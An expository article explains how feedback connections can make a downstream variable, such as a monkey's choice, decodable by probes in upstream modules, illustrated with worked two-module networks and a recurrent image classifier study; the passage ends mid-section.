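# When feedback connections make a downstream variable decodable in upstream modules

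## What a probe shows and how feedback can mislead it

Probing is a way to find out what information the parts of a neural network hold. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activity of one part, and trains a second, much simpler model to predict a variable from that activity, such as the category of an object or the choice an animal is about to make. This simpler model, called the probe, is usually linear, meaning that it takes a weighted sum of the recorded activity. If the probe predicts the variable above chance on data it wasn't trained on, the variable is decodable from that part of the network. Neuroscientists apply the same method to brain recordings and usually call it decoding.

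Probing can mislead when a network has feedback connections. Suppose a late part of the network computes a decision and sends it back to all the earlier parts. A moment later, probes on every part predict the decision, including the one nearest the input. An analyst who looks only at the probes' scores may conclude that the earliest part makes the decision, when it only holds a copy.

*Joint encoding of stimulus and decision in monkey primary visual cortex* (Yiling, Klon-Lipok and Singer, 2023) reports recordings from two monkeys' primary visual cortex (V1), the main entry point for visual signals into the cortex. Each monkey saw two pictures separated by a wait of a second and a half, then moved a lever one way if they matched and the other way if they did not. In one monkey, a probe on V1 predicted the lever movement from 157 milliseconds after the second picture appeared, while the average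 reaction took 632 milliseconds. The researchers also trained the probe on correct trials and tested it on trials where the monkey chose wrongly. Its output matched the right answer only about 44% of the time, worse than guessing, so it was following the monkey's choice. The researchers conclude that the signal in all likelihood came from higher areas rather than V1 itself, because it arrived late and because of earlier work on rodents, but they did not block the connections from those areas to see whether the signal would disappear.

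### Modules, feedback and unrolling

A module is any part of a network that the analyst treats as a whole, such as one layer of an image classifier, a group of units, or a brain area like V1. A module is upstream of another if it comes earlier on the path from input to output, and downstream if it comes later. For example, V1 is upstream of the areas that plan the lever movement. In a feedforward network, activity travels only downstream. A feedback connection carries activity from a downstream module to an upstream one, where it takes effect at a later time step. For example, a connection from the last layer of an image classifier to its first changes how the first layer responds on the next pass over the same image. Many networks also have lateral connections, which return a module's output to the module itself. A network with lateral or feedback connections is recurrent.

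van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, explain how to draw such a network without loops. The trick is called unrolling. One writes out a separate copy of every module for each time step, all with the same connection strengths, or weights. A feedback connection then runs from the downstream module's copy at one step to the upstream module's copy at the next, and every arrow points forward. For a network with an upstream module A and a downstream module B, running for two steps, the main path looks like this:

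input → A at step 1 → B at step 1 → A at step 2 → B at step 2

Any recurrent network that runs for a finite number of steps has an equivalent feedforward network of this kind. The drawing also shows the source of the probing error. A is upstream of B in the wiring, but A at step 2 comes after B at step 1, so it can hold anything B had computed by then.

### Feedback of activity is not the backward flow of gradients

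Training also sends signals backwards through a network, and these are easy to confuse with feedback. *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (2019) describes a forward path and a backward path. On the forward path, each layer passes its activity to the next until the network produces an output. The backward path starts from the error in that output and works back from the last layer, calculating how a change in each layer's activity would change the error. Backpropagation uses these gradients to adjust the weights, but they do not change the activity in the current pass. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018) describes backpropagation as a mode of information propagation "that does not influence neural activity". An ordinary feedforward classifier therefore has gradients flowing backwards during training but no feedback when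 it runs, so a probe on its first layer cannot pick up a decision sent back from the last layer.

Gradients still matter indirectly because they shape the weights of upstream modules. After enough training, an upstream module may itself compute something that later modules need. Cutting feedback can therefore give different results from retraining without it. Cutting feedback means setting the feedback connections to zero, or silencing them, while the trained network runs, which leaves the upstream module's trained weights unchanged. Retraining without feedback means training a new network that never had those connections, and its upstream module may end up with quite different weights.

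Some learning methods separate computation from learning less cleanly. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) lists equilibrium propagation and predictive coding among the methods that update weights locally once the network's activity has settled. In these methods, feedback changes the activity, and the changed activity then determines the weight updates. Some theories of learning in the cortex propose something similar. A signal that arrives upstream in such a system could be part of the current computation, part of learning, or both.

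### Presence, origin and use

A probe score is direct evidence only that a variable is present in a module. People tend to also take it as evidence that the module computed the variable and that the network uses it there.

Belinkov (2021) describes the method formally in *Probing Classifiers*. A model *f* maps an input *x* to an output and produces internal activity *f_l(x)* at layer *l*. Researchers train *f* first, then hold it fixed while they train a probe *g* to predict the property of interest from *f_l(x)*. This procedure doesn't test what *f* does with the property, so a successful probe doesn't show that *f* uses it. Alain and Bengio, who introduced the word "probes" for these classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), kept the probe separate from the model by blocking gradients between them, so that measuring the model would not change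 it.

A linear probe can miss a variable that is encoded nonlinearly, so a low score doesn't show that the variable is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

The origin of a variable is the module and time step at which it is first computed from inputs that did not already carry it in decodable form. The definition refers to decodable form because, in a feedforward network without internal noise, every layer's activity is a function of the input, so a layer can change the form of information about the input but cannot add to it. For example, the pixels of a photograph determine whether it shows a cat, but a linear probe will do badly at detecting the cat from the pixels and may do well from a late layer.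 A variable's origin therefore depends on the choice of probe, since a stronger probe may find the variable earlier. A fed-back signal is a variable that is present in an upstream module because a feedback connection brought it there.

It also assumes that the computation happens in a particular place. Yiling and colleagues doubt this for the cortex. They propose that the interconnected areas converge on the answer together, and that V1 comes to hold the choice during that process rather than after a finished result has travelled back area by area. They predict that the choice should become decodable in all the connected areas at about the same time, give or take a few milliseconds of transmission delay, which others could test. If they are right, there is no good answer to which single area computed the choice, though one can still ask whether V1 would hold it without input from the others.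 Artificial networks raise a related difficulty. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) tried three measures of whether a sub-network can do a sub-task independently, including one based on a retrained readout, which is in effect a probe, but none was entirely satisfactory on its own.

Whether information is used depends on what later steps do with it. Activity may contain what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information from earlier processing, which no later step uses. Belinkov describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which they trained a model on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example. Knowing the property could not help with the task, but a probe could still learn to predict it from the model's activity. Something similar happens among neurons. *A micro-pool model for decision-related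 signals in visual cortical areas* (Parker, 2013) simulated 40 neurons with correlated activity and added a choice signal to just one of them. The other 39 then predicted the choice as well. Neuroscientists call such neurons "innocent bystanders" because they carry information about the decision without influencing it.

A network may also use the signal it feeds back. Thorat, Aldegheri and Kietzmann (2021), in *Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks*, swapped the feedback in an image classifier for feedback from a different image. When the new feedback signalled the wrong location for the object, the classifier made more mistakes than it did after a control change of matched size, so it was using location information that arrived by feedback. The result doesn't show where the network first computed the location, so evidence that a network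 uses a variable can't establish where the variable originated either.

### What pooling over time hides

Suppose modules A and B perform the monkeys' task. A receives only the picture now on the screen. B also has a memory of the earlier picture, compares the two, and sends the verdict, match or no match, back to A. At step 1, A holds the current picture, which carries no information about the verdict if each picture is a match half the time. B computes the verdict during the same step, and A receives it at step 2.

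If an analyst records A at both steps, joins the recordings into one list of numbers, and trains a single probe on it, the probe does very well because the half of the list from step 2 contains the verdict. The score shows that A holds the verdict at some point, but not where the verdict came from or whether B uses it. The probe would have scored the same if A had its own memory and made the comparison itself, if B ignored everything A did at step 2, or both.

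Analysts of brain recordings pool time in this way when they count a neuron's spikes over a long window. *Rapid shape detection signals in area V4*, a study of an intermediate visual area, raises the possibility that a single burst of activity in one neuron starts out purely sensory, then contributes to the decision, and ends by reflecting the eye movement the animal is about to make. A count over the whole burst would mix all three.

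Training a separate probe for each time step is an improvement, and it works in the example, where the probe on A is at chance at step 1 and succeeds at step 2. But a delay does not establish feedback, because a module with lateral connections may need several steps to compute the variable on its own. Comparing two modules can also mislead. Parker points out that if a third source sends a signal to both, and the signal reaches one sooner, that module's activity will seem to drive the other's. *Reward-related choices determine information timing and flow across macaque lateral prefrontal cortex* makes the general point that relative timing gives only indirect evidence of how information flows. The timing argument for V1 has this weakness too, although the rodent evidence lends it some support.

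### Other reasons a variable may be decodable upstream

Feedback is one explanation among several, and often not the first to consider.

The variable may already have been in the input. In studies that Belinkov reviews, probes trained on networks with randomised weights still extracted a good deal of information. These networks had learned nothing, so the information must have come from the input.

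A probe on upstream neurons may predict a choice because noise in those neurons helped cause it. When a stimulus is ambiguous, a chance fluctuation in sensory neurons can tip the choice one way. Parker contrasts this "bottom-up" account with a "top-down" one, in which the signal comes from elsewhere in the brain. Much of the debate over choice probability, a measure of how well a single neuron predicts a choice, is about which account is right.

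Training may also have led the upstream module to compute the variable locally. Thorat and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a purely feedforward network, trained only to name objects, also carried information about properties irrelevant to the names, which could not have come from feedback.

Finally, the network's output may have returned through the outside world. An animal feels and sees the results of its own movements, and a language model takes in each word it produces as part of its next input. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, recorded from 139 mice that answered a visual question by turning a wheel, and could decode the wheel's speed from 163 of 201 brain regions. They list sensation from the moving body as one of the sources. To keep it out of their analysis of the mice's choices, they used only activity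 from the tenth of a second before the wheel first moved. This excludes sensation caused by turning the wheel, but perhaps not sensation caused by smaller, earlier movements. *Pyramidal cell types drive functionally distinct cortical activity patterns during decision-making* reports choice signals that grew slowly in the whisker and nose areas of mice, and suggests subtle face movements as a possible cause.

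Cutting the feedback connections inside the network helps to distinguish these explanations, because the resulting pattern is different for each one. The table applies if only one explanation is correct and the network can still reach a decision after the cut.

| Why the variable is decodable upstream | What a probe should find upstream after the cut |
|---|---|
| A feedback connection brought it | Chance performance at every step |
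| It was already in the input | No change; a probe on the input itself also succeeds |
| Upstream noise helped to cause the decision | Still decodable with the stimulus held fixed, and before the decision is complete |
| The upstream module computes it locally | Still decodable in the module, though not in the input |
| The output returned through the outside world | Still decodable, but only after the output; gone if the experimenter blocks or replaces the returning input |

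Real networks often mix these, and then the score drops only partway. A full drop can also mislead. Parker describes a bias that reaches sensory neurons from elsewhere in the brain and also sways the choice. This bias exists before the stimulus appears, perhaps because one answer has recently earned more rewards. Cutting feedback would remove it from the sensory neurons, just as it would remove a decision sent back to them. Probing activity from before the stimulus can help, since a bias may already be decodable by then and a judgement about the stimulus cannot be.

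## A two-module network worked by hand

Three small constructed networks illustrate how cutting or replacing feedback changes a probe's score. They are simple enough to solve exactly and don't model any real brain or trained network. Each has an upstream module A and a downstream module B. In the copying network, A holds a variable only because B sends it back. In the mixed network, A helps cause the variable and then receives it as feedback. In the amplifying network, the variable enters at A, and the loop between A and B strengthens it.

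In all three, A updates before B at each step, so A has received no feedback at step 1. The input stays constant during a trial and varies at random between trials. All scores are what a probe would reach with unlimited data. Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) = 0.841.

### Copying

The copying network has two independent inputs, a and b, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. B multiplies them to get y = ab, which is +1 when the inputs match and −1 when they differ. A has three units. Two hold a and b, and the third receives the feedback:

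third unit at step t = g × (y at step t − 1) + noise

The feedback strength g is 0.5, and the noise is drawn anew at each step with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25. The probe is a linear regression that predicts y from the three units. Its score is R², the share of the variance in y that the prediction accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

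At step 1 the third unit contains only noise, and the other two don't help a linear probe either. The product of a and y is a²b, which equals b, and b averages zero, so a and y are uncorrelated. By the same argument, b and y are uncorrelated too. The regression therefore gives both units zero weight, and R² is 0.

Multiplying two signs is equivalent to XOR, which is true when its two inputs differ. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) uses XOR as its standard example of information that exists only in a combination. The two inputs together give one bit about the output, but either one alone gives none. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a navigation experiment in which the direction of the reward depended on the XOR of two cues. A linear decoder can't read that direction from a population in which each cell carries only one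 of the cues.

From step 2 the third unit contains 0.5y plus noise. Its variance is 0.25 from y and 0.0625 from the noise, and with a single useful predictor R² is the signal's share of that total:

R² = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8

With the feedback cut (g = 0), the third unit holds only noise at every step, so a probe fitted after the cut has an R² of 0. B still gives the right answer on every trial because its answer depends only on a and b. So although module A held y before the cut, the network did not use it there.

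Now suppose the analyst averages A's activity over four steps before fitting the probe. The third unit carries 0.5y at three of the four steps, so its average contains 0.375y. Averaging four independent noise values divides their variance by four, to 0.0156. The signal's variance is 0.375², or 0.1406, which gives

R² = 0.1406 / (0.1406 + 0.0156) = 0.9

The averaged probe scores higher than a probe on any single step, but averaging hides the zero at step 1. Joining the four recordings into one long list instead of averaging them gives 0.92. Averaging over a longer window of ten steps makes this problem worse and gives 0.97. Cutting the feedback returns the score to 0 whatever the length of the window, so it still works on averaged data and is useful when a recording method is too slow to separate the steps.

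A nonlinear probe would score perfectly at step 1 instead of zero, because it can multiply a by b to recover y before any feedback arrives. The probe would then be doing the multiplication that B does. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) makes the general point that if a probe can approximate any function, its success may come from its own power rather than from the representation being studied. The nonlinear probe would also score perfectly after the cut, so someone using it would see no effect of feedback.

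Scoring a linear probe by accuracy can be misleading, because a straight boundary can classify three of the four combinations of a and b correctly, for example by predicting a match only when both are +1. A probe fitted to maximise accuracy could therefore reach 75% at step 1, with no feedback and no unit that represents y. Ordinary linear and logistic regression don't find this boundary, because their best weights on a and b are zero when all four combinations are equally common.

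The zero also depends on A holding a and b in separate units. Adding one more unit that outputs a + b when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise is enough to change the result. Call its output r. Then

y = 2r − a − b − 1

for all four combinations of inputs, and a linear probe on A has an R² of 1 at step 1. Under the definition of origin used here, y would now originate in A. B would be repeating a computation that A had already put within reach of a linear probe.

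Real modules contain many such nonlinear units, and this can happen without training. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two hidden variables through fixed random functions into a small untrained network. A linear probe recovered the variables almost perfectly once the network had about 100 hidden units. They conclude that with enough random features, almost any sufficiently smooth target becomes linearly decodable. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation that trained models commonly contain directions from which the XOR of two input features can be read. The copying network's score of zero may therefore never occur in a real upstream module, so the score at step 1, or after a cut, is the right baseline for judging what feedback adds.

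The share of a module's activity that a variable explains may not show whether the variable was copied from another module. Kutluozen and colleagues measure this share for a related purpose, reversing the regression to see how much of the activity the variable predicts. This helps them tell whether a variable dominates a representation or takes up only a small part of it. In the copying network at step 2, y accounts for 0.25 out of a total variance of 2.3125 across A's three units, or 11%. If A instead holds a, b and the extra unit r, with no feedback, y accounts for 9%. The share is low in both cases, although y comes from B in the first and from A in the second.

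### Mixed

In the mixed network, upstream noise helps to cause the choice, and feedback then strengthens the trace of the choice upstream. Module A holds a random value n, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. B adds an independent random value m with the same distribution and chooses according to the sign of the sum:

c = sign(n + m)

Both values stay the same until the trial ends. There is no stimulus, which corresponds to an experiment where the stimulus favours neither answer.

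Without feedback, the best probe on A predicts c from the sign of n. The sum n + m has variance 2, so its correlation with n is 1/√2. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, give the formula needed here, known as Sheppard's theorem. Two normal variables with mean 0 and correlation ρ are both positive with probability

¼ × (1 + (2/π) arcsin ρ)

The two variables are both negative as often as they are both positive, so the probability that their signs agree is twice the probability that both are positive. For ρ = 1/√2, arcsin ρ is π/4, and the probability of agreement is ½ × 1.5 = 0.75. The probe is therefore right on 75% of trials, although A has received nothing from B.

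Now B sends its choice back, so that from step 2 A holds n + gc. This doesn't alter the choice, because it pushes the sum n + m further in the direction it already had. But it makes the choice much easier to read from A. Take the trials on which c = +1. For a given n, B chooses +1 with probability Φ(n), and it chooses +1 on half of all trials. Writing φ for the density of the normal distribution, the density of n on these trials is therefore 2φ(n)Φ(n), which is the derivative of Φ(n)². The probe is correct when n + g is positive, meaning that n is greater than −g, and this has probability

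1 − Φ(−g)²

The result for c = −1 is the same by symmetry. With g = 0 the formula again gives an accuracy of 0.75, and with g = 1 it gives 1 − 0.159² = 0.975. If the analyst averages four steps, the first without feedback, the average contains 0.75c and the accuracy is 0.949.

Cutting the feedback returns the accuracy to 0.75, because the noise in A still helps produce the choice. Feedback therefore accounts for the rise from 0.75 to 0.975, and the noise in A accounts for the rest. An analyst who expected accuracy to fall to chance might wrongly conclude that the cut had failed or that feedback played no part. Parker describes a similar loop, in which a "bottom-up" effect may enter the central nervous system and later emerge as a "top-down" effect at another site. In the mixed network, the effect returns to the site where it started.

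The probe's accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether A influences B or B influences A. In a different network, B chooses at random and A plays no part in the choice, but B sends its choice back to A, where it is added to unrelated noise of variance 1. The probe's accuracy is then Φ(g), which is 0.75 when g = 0.674. Accuracy is also 0.75 in the mixed network without its feedback, where A's noise helps cause the choice. Cutting the feedback distinguishes the two networks, because accuracy falls to 0.5 in this one and stays at 0.75 in the mixed one.

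Choice probability doesn't distinguish them either. *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses* (Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner, 2021) defines it as the probability that a neuron's activity on a random trial with one choice exceeds its activity on a random trial with the other. It is 5/6, or 0.833, for the mixed network without feedback and 0.830 for the network with only feedback, a difference that no realistic experiment would detect.

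Chicharro and colleagues show that this is to be expected. They assume that the choice depends on whether some continuous decision variable passes a threshold, and they derive the choice probability from the neuron's correlation with that variable. For equally frequent choices and weak correlations, the formula is approximately

choice probability ≈ ½ + (√2/π) × correlation

The approximation holds whether the neuron influences the decision variable, receives feedback from it, or both. For the mixed network's correlation of 1/√2, it gives 0.818, close to the exact value of 0.833 even though the correlation is not weak.

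Comparing many neurons doesn't settle the direction either, because feedforward and feedback accounts can predict the same pattern. In the standard feedforward account, noise in sensory neurons causes the choice, and choice probabilities rise in proportion to the neurons' sensitivity to the stimulus if the brain combines their signals in the best linear way. *Task-induced neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference* derives the same relationship from feedback of the animal's beliefs to its sensory areas.

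### Amplifying

In the amplifying network, the variable is a signal s, equal to +1 or −1, which enters at A. B scales A's activity by w and sends the result back with strength f:

A = s + fB
B = wA

With f = 1 and w = 0.5, A holds s at step 1 and B holds 0.5s. A receives B's 0.5s at step 2 and rises to 1.5s, then to 1.75s at step 3 and 1.875s at step 4, approaching 2s. Substituting one equation into the other gives the limit, A = s / (1 − fw) = 2s, and so B = s. The loop doubles the activity in both modules. The activity settles because fw, the factor by which a signal changes on one trip round the loop, is below 1.

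Suppose the recording adds noise with mean 0 and variance 1 to each measurement, and the probe predicts from the sign of each measurement. Its accuracy on A is Φ(1) = 0.841 at step 1, 0.933 at step 2, and Φ(2) = 0.977 once the loop has settled. Cutting the feedback leaves A at s, so the probe's accuracy there falls from 0.977 to 0.841. In B, activity falls from s to 0.5s and accuracy from 0.841 to 0.691.

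The drop in A after cutting the loop shows that the loop contributed to the score, but it doesn't prove that s originated in B. Here, s entered at A, and B only returned a scaled copy of what A had sent. A drop can therefore occur even when the loop only amplifies s.

The accuracy that remains after the cut is more informative, because a score of 0.841 in A can't have come from the removed feedback. But it can be hard to detect in noisy recordings. If the recording noise has a standard deviation of 10, accuracy in A is 57.9% with feedback and 54.0% without it. With 400 test trials, the standard error of a probe at chance is 2.5 percentage points, so the score with feedback is a little over three standard errors above chance and the score without it is only about 1.6 above. The analyst would probably report that the signal disappeared when the feedback was cut, and this network would look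 just like the copying network.

The drop also depends on where the noise enters. The loop helps the probe here because the noise is added after the amplification. If the noise instead arrived in A together with s and stayed constant through the trial, the loop would double both, and the probe would do equally well with and without feedback. So an unchanged score does not show that the loop was inactive.

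A similar arrangement exists in the visual cortex of mice. *Binocular matching of thalamocortical and intracortical circuits in the mouse visual cortex* describes cells in the cortex's layer 4, which receive input from neighbouring cortical cells and from the thalamus, a relay station on the way from the eye. Earlier experiments had found that the thalamic input determines which edge orientation each cell responds to, and that the cortical circuits amplify this input linearly. The researchers isolated the thalamic input by using light to activate inhibitory neurons, which silenced the cortex's excitatory neurons. The amplification comes from cells in the same area rather than from a downstream module, but here too, silencing the amplifying cells weakens the response to orientation even though the preference comes from the thalamic input.

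The same kind of intervention can also point to an origin in the cortex. *Local and thalamic origins of correlated ongoing and sensory-evoked cortical activities* describes silencing cortical firing in the whisker area of mice and recording the thalamic input that remained. Neighbouring cells normally vary together from one whisker stimulus to the next. These shared variations bore little relation to those in the thalamic input, so the researchers concluded that the cells' shared variations arise within the cortex. In both experiments, the evidence about origin came from examining the input that survived the silencing, and measuring the drop alone would not have provided it.

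### Swapping the feedback

Swapping replaces the feedback on one trial with feedback recorded on a donor trial. The analyst trains the probe on normal trials, leaves it unchanged, and checks whether its output on swapped trials matches the donor's value or the trial's own. The donor's value may be the opposite of the trial's own on every trial, or it may be independent and agree half the time. Independent donors are useful because whether the output matches one value then doesn't predict whether it matches the other.

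In the copying network, the probe depends only on the third unit, which now carries the donor's y. The sign of the probe's output matches the donor's y on 97.7% of trials, since Φ(0.5/0.25) = Φ(2) ≈ 0.977. It matches the trial's own y on 50% of trials if the donor's y is independent of it and on 2.3% if the donor's y is opposite. B's output stays correct throughout, which confirms that B doesn't use the copy in A.

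In the mixed network, with g = 1 and an independent donor choice d, A holds n + d. Because n is unrelated to d, the probe matches the donor choice on Φ(1) = 84% of trials. How often it matches the trial's own first choice depends on whether the donor choice agrees with it. When the two agree, nothing has changed and the probe matches the first choice on 97.5% of trials. When they disagree, the probe matches the first choice only if n outweighs d, which happens with probability 1 − Φ(1)², or 29%. The average is 63%, which is above 50% because n helped to cause the first choice and is still in A.

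Cutting the feedback never changes B's choice, because the true feedback only supports the choice B has already made. Swapping in feedback from an opposite donor reverses the choice whenever n + m lies between −1 and 1, which happens on 52% of trials. To an analyst who only cut the connection and watched the network's output, the feedback would appear to have no influence on behaviour.

In the amplifying network, suppose the donor feedback comes from a settled loop and so has strength 1. An opposite donor then contributes −s, so A holds s − s = 0, the probe falls to chance, and B's activity falls to zero. With an independent donor, A holds 2s on half the trials and 0 on the other half. The probe then matches the trial's own signal and the donor's equally often, on 74% of trials, because at these settings the input and the feedback contribute equal amounts to A. A strong response to the donor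 therefore shows that feedback contributes to the decoded value, but not that the value originated in B. The score at step 1, before any feedback arrives, shows that s was in A first.

The table shows the results for A, with the effect of an opposite donor on B in the last column. Later scores are for step 2 onwards in the copying and mixed networks, and for the settled loop in the amplifying network. Scores for A are the percentage of trials on which the probe gets the sign right, except where the table gives R².

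| Network | A at step 1 | A later | A after cutting | A with an independent donor | B with an opposite donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying (g = 0.5) | R² = 0 | R² = 0.8 | R² = 0 | Matches donor 98%, own value 50% | Output unchanged |
| Mixed (g = 1) | 75% | 97.5% | 75% | Matches donor 84%, own first choice 63% | Choice reverses on 52% of trials |
| Amplifying (f = 1, w = 0.5) | 84% | 98% | 84% | Matches donor 74%, own value 74% | Activity falls to zero |

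## A vision network that sends object properties back to its input

The equations of the three constructed networks show where each variable arises, but in a trained network researchers have to find this out by experiment. Thorat and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on a small image classifier whose feedback connections reach back to the input image. They asked what the feedback carries and whether the network uses it. The network's design also partly shows where it first computes a variable, though they did not set out to find this.

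### The network and its images

The classifier has two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the picture, followed by a fully connected layer of 128 units. It processes the same picture for four time steps. Each of the three layers has a lateral connection to itself and top-down connections to everything upstream of it, including the input. From step 2 onwards, the first convolutional layer receives a version of the picture that feedback has altered. The network classifies the object using the fully connected layer's combined activity from all four steps.

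Feedback acts by multiplication. For layer *l* at step *t*, the activity *y* is

y(l, t) = ReLU(F) × (1 + L + T)

F is the feedforward signal from the layer below at the same step, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. L is the lateral signal from the layer's own activity at step t − 1, and T is the sum of the top-down signals from all later layers at step t − 1. An L + T of 0.5 raises a unit's activity by half, and an L + T of −0.5 halves it. A unit with no feedforward signal stays at zero whatever the feedback. At step 1 there is no earlier activity, so the bracket equals 1 and the network is purely feedforward.

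At the input, the picture replaces ReLU(F), and the researchers keep the result between 0 and 1. Feedback can brighten or dim parts of the picture, but it can't change black pixels. It can still make a pixel carry a new variable. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.5 in every picture, and feedback changes it to 0.6 when the object is on the left and 0.4 when it is on the right. The pixel's brightness now shows which side the object is on.

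Each picture is 100 pixels square and contains one intact object from one of 20 categories, ten of handwritten digits and ten of clothing and accessories. It also contains seven scrambled objects as clutter, which the researchers made by cutting each object into nine square blocks and shuffling the blocks. Every quarter of the picture contains two objects, one on top of the other, and the intact object always lies on top of a scrambled one. Brightness alone is therefore a poor guide to where the intact object is.

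The intact object's tilt, size and location vary independently of its category. The object is tilted 30 degrees clockwise or anticlockwise, scaled to 0.9 or 1.5 times its original size, and placed on the left or right and at the top or bottom. The researchers average the results for horizontal and vertical position and report them as location. Tilt, size and each position have two possible values, apart from a little random jitter, so a probe that guesses is right half the time.

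### What the probes found

The researchers trained five copies of the network from different random starting weights. On average these named the object correctly in 81.2% of 10,000 test pictures, where guessing would give 5%. For every layer and step, the researchers then trained linear probes on 800 pictures and tested them on 200 others. Averaged over layers, networks and the three properties, the probes' accuracy rose at each step:

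| Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65.2% | 73.0% | 82.5% | 84.9% |

The rise also occurred at the input. Feedback only rescales the pixels there, so the researchers could look at the altered pictures, in which the clutter faded over the four steps while the intact object remained. They had trained the network only to name the object correctly, not to find its location or clean up the picture.

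The effect depended on the clutter. When the researchers trained new networks on pictures without clutter, the probes were more accurate overall, their accuracy changed less from step to step, and the feedback no longer picked out the object's location. The original networks could remove clutter around an object without recognising it. They did so for handwritten Japanese characters, which were not in their training data. Probes could barely decode the category of these characters, but could decode their location, size and tilt.

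The researchers also trained probes on the recurrent signal alone, L + T, from step 2 onwards. The probes decoded all three properties and the category, increasingly well over time. The connections therefore carried the properties, but the network might not have used them.

### Feedback from an altered picture

To test whether the network uses the information in its feedback, Thorat and colleagues ran two copies of it. One received the original picture, and the other received the same picture with one property changed, such as the object moved from top to bottom. At a chosen step, they took the recurrent signal arriving at one layer of the second copy and put it into the same layer of the first. In this example, the first copy then had the original picture but feedback that signalled the wrong location.

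Almost any disturbance to a network can cause mistakes, so the researchers compared this swap with a control of the same size. They shuffled the elements of the feedback at random, so that the change no longer pointed consistently towards a different location, size or tilt. Their measure of how much a property matters is

functional importance = (accuracy with control − accuracy with swap) / original accuracy

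For example, if a network scored 80% normally, 76% with the control and 60% with the swap, the functional importance would be 0.2.

How well the control matches the swap depends on what the researchers shuffled. Suppose the original feedback is (3, 1, 0) and the feedback from the altered picture is (3, 0, 1). The difference is (0, −1, 1), with a length of about 1.4. Shuffling this difference and adding it back to the original might give (4, 1, −1), which is also 1.4 away from the original. Shuffling the altered feedback itself might give (0, 1, 3), which is 4.2 away. The appendix describes shuffling the feedback itself, but it also states that the control differs from the original by the same amount as the swap, which in general is true only for shuffling the difference. If the control was the larger disturbance, it probably lowered the control accuracy and made the scores for functional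 importance too small. This could have hidden a weak effect, but it would not account for a positive score.

Location mattered in the feedback to the input at steps 3 and 4, when most of the clutter disappeared. Size, tilt and category also mattered in the signals to the convolutional layers. To test category, the researchers swapped a digit for either another digit or an item of clothing. The swap between digits and clothing had at least as large an effect, so part of what the network uses may be quite coarse.

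The lateral connection on the fully connected layer gave a different result. Probes could read the properties and the category from the signal it carried, but swapping that signal did no more harm than the control. Removing the connection from the trained network did not reduce its accuracy, so the network didn't need the signal. One possible reason is that the output already receives the layer's activity from every step, so sending it back to the layer adds little.

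### Whether feedback supplied the location or clarified it

Step 1 has no feedback and, at the input, is equivalent to cutting the feedback in the same trained network. The input has no lateral connections, so only the top-down connections can change it from the original picture at later steps. Setting those to zero would leave the input as the same picture at every step, and a new probe on it would score the same as at step 1. The whole rise in probe score at the input must therefore come from feedback, and showing this requires no further experiment.

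The cause of the rise is less certain in the convolutional layers, because their lateral connections also take effect from step 2. Thorat and colleagues report removing only the connection on the fully connected layer, so their results do not separate the lateral contribution from the top-down one.

The scores at step 1 also come from weights that the network learned with feedback running. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent feedback improves feedforward representations in deep neural networks*, found that such training can change the feedforward weights a good deal. They added lateral connections and three feedback loops to VGG16, a standard image classifier, and trained it with four rounds of feedback. On very noisy photographs, the ordinary classifier was right 13.0% of the time and the new one 18.2%. With the feedback and lateral connections switched off, the new one still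 scored 18.0%, keeping 96% of the improvement. The activity patterns for different object classes were also further apart relative to their spread, even in the earliest layer to receive feedback, and most of this increase remained with feedback off. Scores at step 1 may therefore be higher than those of a network that never had feedback, but checking this would require retraining without feedback. This doesn't affect the comparison at the input, which has no trained weights before it.

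The feedback's contribution is harder to determine. Suppose a picture has the intact object in one half and fragments in the other, and each half has a total brightness of 10. A probe that receives only these two totals performs at chance, because they are equal wherever the object is. If later layers detect the intact object and send back a signal that cuts the total brightness of the fragments' half to 5, the probe can identify the object's location perfectly from the two totals.

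The original pixels already determined the location, so in a network without internal noise the feedback could only change how the location was encoded. But the encoding that the probe can read came from downstream, where the network distinguished the intact object from the fragments, so the location in the simplified picture originates downstream under the definition of origin used here.

The researchers report that the properties were decodable in every layer at every step, so the input already carried them in partly decodable form before any feedback arrived. Feedback then made them easier to decode. The input layer only holds pixels and cannot find the object itself, though an analyst who looked only at step 4 might think it had. The effect of feedback also doesn't show that the location was absent from the picture beforehand. The networks trained without clutter support this interpretation.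 With a single object on a black background, brightness gives the location straight away, which leaves little for feedback to clarify.

In a noisy system, feedback can preserve information as well as change its form. Rodríguez, Giménez and Malo (2026), in *Information in a recurrent Retina-V1 network with realistic noise, feedback and nonlinearities*, modelled the path from the eye to V1 with noise. Normally each noisy stage loses some information about the image. In their model, feedback from V1 to the relay station before it reduced this loss, provided the feedback was weak enough for the activity to settle. They measured the information directly rather than training a probe, so a decoder might not benefit to the same degree.

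The swap tests whether the network uses the information in the feedback, not where that information originated, as the example of the amplifying network illustrated. It therefore does not help decide whether feedback supplies the input with new information or clarifies information already there. Thorat and colleagues measured how often the network named the object correctly after the swap, but did not test whether a probe on the input then decoded the donor picture's location.

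### Adding instead of multiplying

The appendix to the study describes a second version of the network, in which feedback adds to the feedforward signal:

y(l, t) = ReLU(F + L + T)

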